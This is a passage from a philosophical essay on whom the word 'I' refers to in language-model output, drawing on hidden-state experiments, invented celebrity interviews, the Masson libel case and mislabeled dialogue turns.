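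*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a version closer to our forum thread. A chat model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. The researchers then split the conversation into branches, one for each illness that still fitted the answers, and asked in each branch whether the patient had that illness. A patient with one illness would confirm it and deny the rest. Ordinary chat models failed this test regardless of size. Still, when such a patient says "I have a fever", "I" clearly means the patient, even though there is no fact about which illness is causing the fever.

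Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler check. They asked 17 chat models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has a number in mind, its probabilities of saying yes should add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was 0.05 or less, so they denied nearly every number. (A total near 1 wouldn't prove that a model had picked a number, since a model that hadn't could give the right proportion of yeses.)

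For user_83, this means that every run has the same internal state after "I", even though some runs go on to describe a nurse and others a physician, so nothing in the network makes that "I" a nurse's. Once the model has written "my third night on the ward as a newly qualified nurse", the speaker's profession is in the text and later posts can follow it.

"Undecided" can be too strong a word. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) studies how a model's preference among a few possible answers can become stable before the model writes one. If the thread's title were "Nurses only", a model might give "nurse" a probability of 0.999 before user_83 had written anything, and it would be pedantic to call the poster's job undecided. But every run would share that preference, so it wouldn't be a choice made in this run. With our numbers, the preference is much weaker.

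### Eight threads from one opening

Kang and colleagues sampled eight continuations of each conversation. If we do the same with "user_83: I was on shift when", we should expect the speaker to be a nurse in about six continuations and a physician in about two. There is roughly a 9% chance that the speaker will be a patient in at least one, perhaps a patient remembering an old job.

Kang and colleagues say the model hasn't made an error when two runs start from the same few traits and add incompatible new ones. The experimenter has only split a group of possible people into two smaller groups. Anyone who wants to keep the new traits has to add them to the text, because the earlier text didn't imply them. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation by the same first author, describes a way to narrow the group much further by starting the text with a long life story, which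 a base model can write in response to a prompt like "Tell me about yourself".

All eight threads begin with the same "I", like the stories in a party game where one player writes "I was on shift when" on a sheet of paper and eight friends each finish a copy. "I" refers to a nurse in one friend's version and a physician in another's. The first player had nobody in mind, so we can only sensibly say they meant whoever turns out to be telling the story.

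The speaker's identity can be settled before her characteristics are. By the convention for forum threads, "I" refers to user_83 from the first word, but later words determine her job. If they make her a nurse, then in that thread she was a nurse all along, just as a novelist can decide in chapter nine that a detective had an unhappy childhood.

The pretence version of the character view is compatible with all of this. So is the created-figure version, though its supporters must decide whether the eight threads contain one unfinished figure or eight. The version in which "I" refers to a simulated entity is harder to reconcile with it, because when the model writes "I", the computation contains no pattern that belongs to a nurse rather than a physician. Either the word refers to nothing until later words supply a pattern, or it refers to a range of possible people, which isn't the kind of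 thing that can be on shift.

On the predictor view, we should expect the speaker to be undecided, because each document that could follow has its own poster for "I" to refer to. If "I" refers to nothing, later words change only whom readers imagine.

The generator view has an advantage here because it makes "I" refer to the same thing, the model's weights, from the first word in all eight threads. But no language model has ever worked a hospital shift, so all eight posts would be false for a reason unrelated to their content.

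If "I" could refer to a speaker only once her characteristics were settled, its referent would depend on something readers can't detect. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated a game in which players guess a five-digit number from hints. One host fixed the number at the start, while the other never fixed one and based each hint on a number picked at random from those still possible. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average with either host, and Kocakir and Ugurdag show that the two produce exactly the same pattern of games. Similarly, readers of a finished thread can't tell whether the poster's job was settled when the first "I" appeared, and they understand the "I" equally well either way.

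### An interview with somebody real

In 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* printed an AI-generated interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who hasn't appeared in public since a brain injury in 2013. On its cover, the magazine promised answers from him and called the interview "deceptively real" (Michigan Public, 2023). One answer began, "I was so badly injured that I lay for months". According to Cyprus Mail (2024), his family later secured €200,000 in compensation from the publisher.

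We don't know what kind of model the magazine used, but a base model could easily continue a transcript with Schumacher's name as a label. His name refers to him through a chain of earlier uses, as "Peano" does, and by the convention for transcripts, "I" refers to whoever the label names. Schumacher, unlike Ben, exists, so the main objection to the character view, that there is nobody for "I" to refer to, doesn't apply.

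The printed answer contains two claims, that Schumacher lay injured for months and that he told the magazine so. The first could be true, but he never gave the interview.

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over quotations that didn't appear in her recordings of him, including one that had him calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". The Court said that a made-up quotation can damage someone in two ways. It can attribute a false factual claim to him, as when an official is quoted admitting to a conviction he never had. It can also make him look bad because he supposedly said it, whether or not the statement is true, as with boasting.

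The Court was deciding a question of libel law, not proposing a theory of reference. But its example of the official makes sense only if the "I" in the invented quotation refers to him. If "I" referred to an imaginary official with the same name, the quotation would contain no falsehood about the real one.

The alternative is that "I" refers to a stand-in, a character who resembles the real person and has the same name. Philosophers disagree about similar cases in historical novels, such as whether the Napoleon of *War and Peace* is the man himself or a fictional substitute. *Esquire Singapore* offered something like the stand-in reading in 2026, after the actor Mackenyu posed for its cover but didn't answer its questions. Kotaku quotes the magazine's explanation that it took his words from earlier interviews and "fed them through an AI programme to formulate new responses". The magazine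 told Marketing-Interactive, in *Esquire SG responds to AI-generated Mackenyu interview backlash*, that it had wanted to explore the "echo of a persona".

The Straits Times' *High profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale* reports that readers objected especially to generated comments, which later disappeared from the article, about Mackenyu's relationship with his late father. They seem to have read the comments as being about two real men, whereas if "I" referred only to an echo, "my father" would refer to the echo's father. This evidence isn't decisive, since people may also find it distasteful to imitate someone this way, even when they know it is an imitation.

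Telling readers that an interview is invented removes the claim that the person quoted said those words, but it doesn't change who "I" refers to. The Supreme Court mentions a television reviewer who printed an imaginary conversation between a station's vice president and a producer. An earlier court had found that no reasonable reader would think the conversation had taken place. Yet the "I" in the vice president's lines must still refer to the vice president, or the piece wouldn't have been about him.

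The best answer is therefore that "I" refers to the named person, as long as the text is recognisably about that person. A shared name isn't enough. If the man running our program has a neighbour called Ben, the beekeeping interview isn't about the neighbour unless something connects it to him, such as an address or an intention that readers can recognise.

The predictor view fits this case well, because a forecast of what Schumacher would say is about Schumacher and can be wrong about him. The simulated-entity version fits badly, because "I" would refer to a pattern that imitates him, and facts about the real man couldn't show that the sentence was false. People who think that generated text has no meaning will still deny that "I" refers to anyone. But those who accept that it has meaning, and say that Ben's "I" fails to refer only because Ben doesn't exist, can't give that reason for Schumacher's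 "I".

A generated sentence can be false of a real person even if it stays in a file and nobody claims that the person said it. Publishing it as an interview adds what Goffman calls a principal, someone who has to stand by the words. In February 2026 the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real source. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called this a failure of the site's own standards. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by someone whom a European journalist had misquoted in the same way, likewise finds little accountability in blaming a chatbot.

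### When a person writes half of the turn

Suppose someone types "BEN: I have" and the model adds "never owned a hive." The network's state depends on the tokens and not on where they came from, so the model would give the next words the same probabilities if it had written "I have" itself.

Under the producer rule, "I" now refers to the typist, because she produced that word. If she keeps two hives, the sentence is false. If she had stopped after "BEN:", the model would have produced "I", and the same sentence would be about the model and would be true, even though the page would look the same.

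It is simplest to say that "I" refers to Ben. Under the intention rule it also refers to him, since the typist presumably wanted to write a line for him. A defender might say that the sentence belongs to both the woman and the language model because both produced it, but then "I" would refer to a pair, and English uses "we" for pairs. If Ben is invented, those who say that an invented speaker's "I" refers to nothing will say the same here, whoever typed the word.

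The model can also write the human user's next turn, as early chat programs did when they had no stop sequence. Phones do something similar when they suggest replies. If a phone offers "I'm on my way", the "I" refers to the phone's owner, and the suggestion is false if she is still in bed. But she hasn't told anyone she is on her way until she taps it.

The same applies if a chat program uses the label "You:" for a user and the model writes "I'm allergic to bees" after it. The sentence is about the user, although she hasn't said it and can delete it. If she leaves it in, the model will process it like the rest of the text, and the next turn may well include advice to carry adrenaline.

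Kang and colleagues compared user turns written by base models with what people had actually written, using MAUVE, a measure on which 1 means that two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot logs, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. MAUVE compares whole collections, so a high score doesn't mean that a given turn is true of a given user. If a model writes eight versions of a real Reddit user's next post, each naming a different home town, most of those towns will be wrong. Posts written for the invented user_83 can't be checked in this way, because that user has no real home town.

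The label "You:" can also stop referring to the user. If someone copies the chat into a new file months later and lets a base model continue it for fifty pages, "You:" soon refers to a character who began as her, unless someone presents the result as a record of what she said.

### The guest who says "I am your thief"

Shuster and colleagues recorded a turn labeled "Guest" in which the speaker says, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" The "I" could refer to the guest, who would then be saying something false about himself, or to the thief, which would make the label wrong.

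The typist of a real conversation may put a line under the wrong name, but there is still a fact about who spoke, and a listener with the recording could check it. There is no recording of a generated turn, so readers have to choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of the text.

The way the model produced the line favours reading "I" as the guest. When the model sampled "thief", "guest" was also fairly likely. If it had sampled "guest" after the same preceding text, the turn would have contained "I am your guest", and nobody would have questioned whom "I" meant. A later word can change what is true of the speaker, as it does for user_83, but it would be strange if the chance selection of that word could also change whom an earlier "I" refers to.

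Later turns could still change the best reading, since a single odd sentence is weaker evidence of swapped labels than a lasting change of roles. If the other character replies, "Then I must be the guest," and the two stay in each other's roles for the rest of the scene, readers would probably decide that the labels had been swapped.

The simulated-entity version again depends on facts readers can't see. If "I" refers to whatever pattern lies behind the word, we would have to know whether the network was representing a guest, a thief or some mixture at that point. On the generator view, we don't have to choose between the guest and the thief, but we also can't explain why the line looks like a mistake, because "I am your guest" would be just as false of a language model.

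### One speaker inside another

A turn can also quote someone else's "I". Ana might say, "Ben told me, 'I will never own a hive,' and I laughed." The first "I" refers to Ben and the second to Ana, although both appear under Ana's label. "I" refers to the labeled speaker except inside a quotation in the turn, where it refers to the person quoted.

The *Masson* case has a real example. Malcolm quotes Masson describing an argument with Kurt Eissler, the head of the Sigmund Freud Archives. In Malcolm's version, Eissler tells him, "I know it is painful for you," and Masson soon answers, "Why should I do that?" There is no "he said" between these lines, but readers can follow the exchange because each new pair of quotation marks begins the other man's reply. Both uses of "I" are inside Masson's speech, which Malcolm quotes in her book, and the Court quotes the book in its opinion.

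The "I" in a quotation refers to the person quoted even if the quotation is inaccurate. If Ben never said he wouldn't own a hive, Ana has misquoted him, and he can complain because the "I" in her quotation refers to him.

A base model samples quotation marks like any other tokens, so it may leave one out. If Ana's sentence had no closing mark, readers might not know whether Ben or Ana had laughed. In forums, where people often copy part of an earlier post above their reply, a missing mark can make user_83 seem to claim another poster's experience as their own. Some turns that seem to contradict their labels could be quotations with missing marks.

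Under the producer rule, none of these marks affects what "I" refers to. Both uses of "I" in Ana's sentence would refer to the generator, so the sentence would mean that the generator laughed at its own remark. Kaplan's exception for quotation avoids this result.

The table compares the three main answers. The middle column assumes that generated text has a meaning, so anyone who denies this would put "nobody" in every row of that column. The last column uses the producer rule.

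| Case | If "I" refers to the character | If "I" refers to nothing when the speaker is invented | If "I" refers to its producer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "user_83: I was on shift when" | user_83, whose job is still open | Nobody | The generator |
| Invented interview under a living person's name | That person | That person | The generator |
| Person types "BEN: I have" and the model finishes | Ben | Nobody | The typist |
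| Model writes the user's own next line | The user | The user | The generator |
| "Guest: … I am your thief!" | The guest, unless later turns show that the label is wrong | Nobody | The generator |
| Ana quotes Ben's "I" | Ben | Nobody | The generator |
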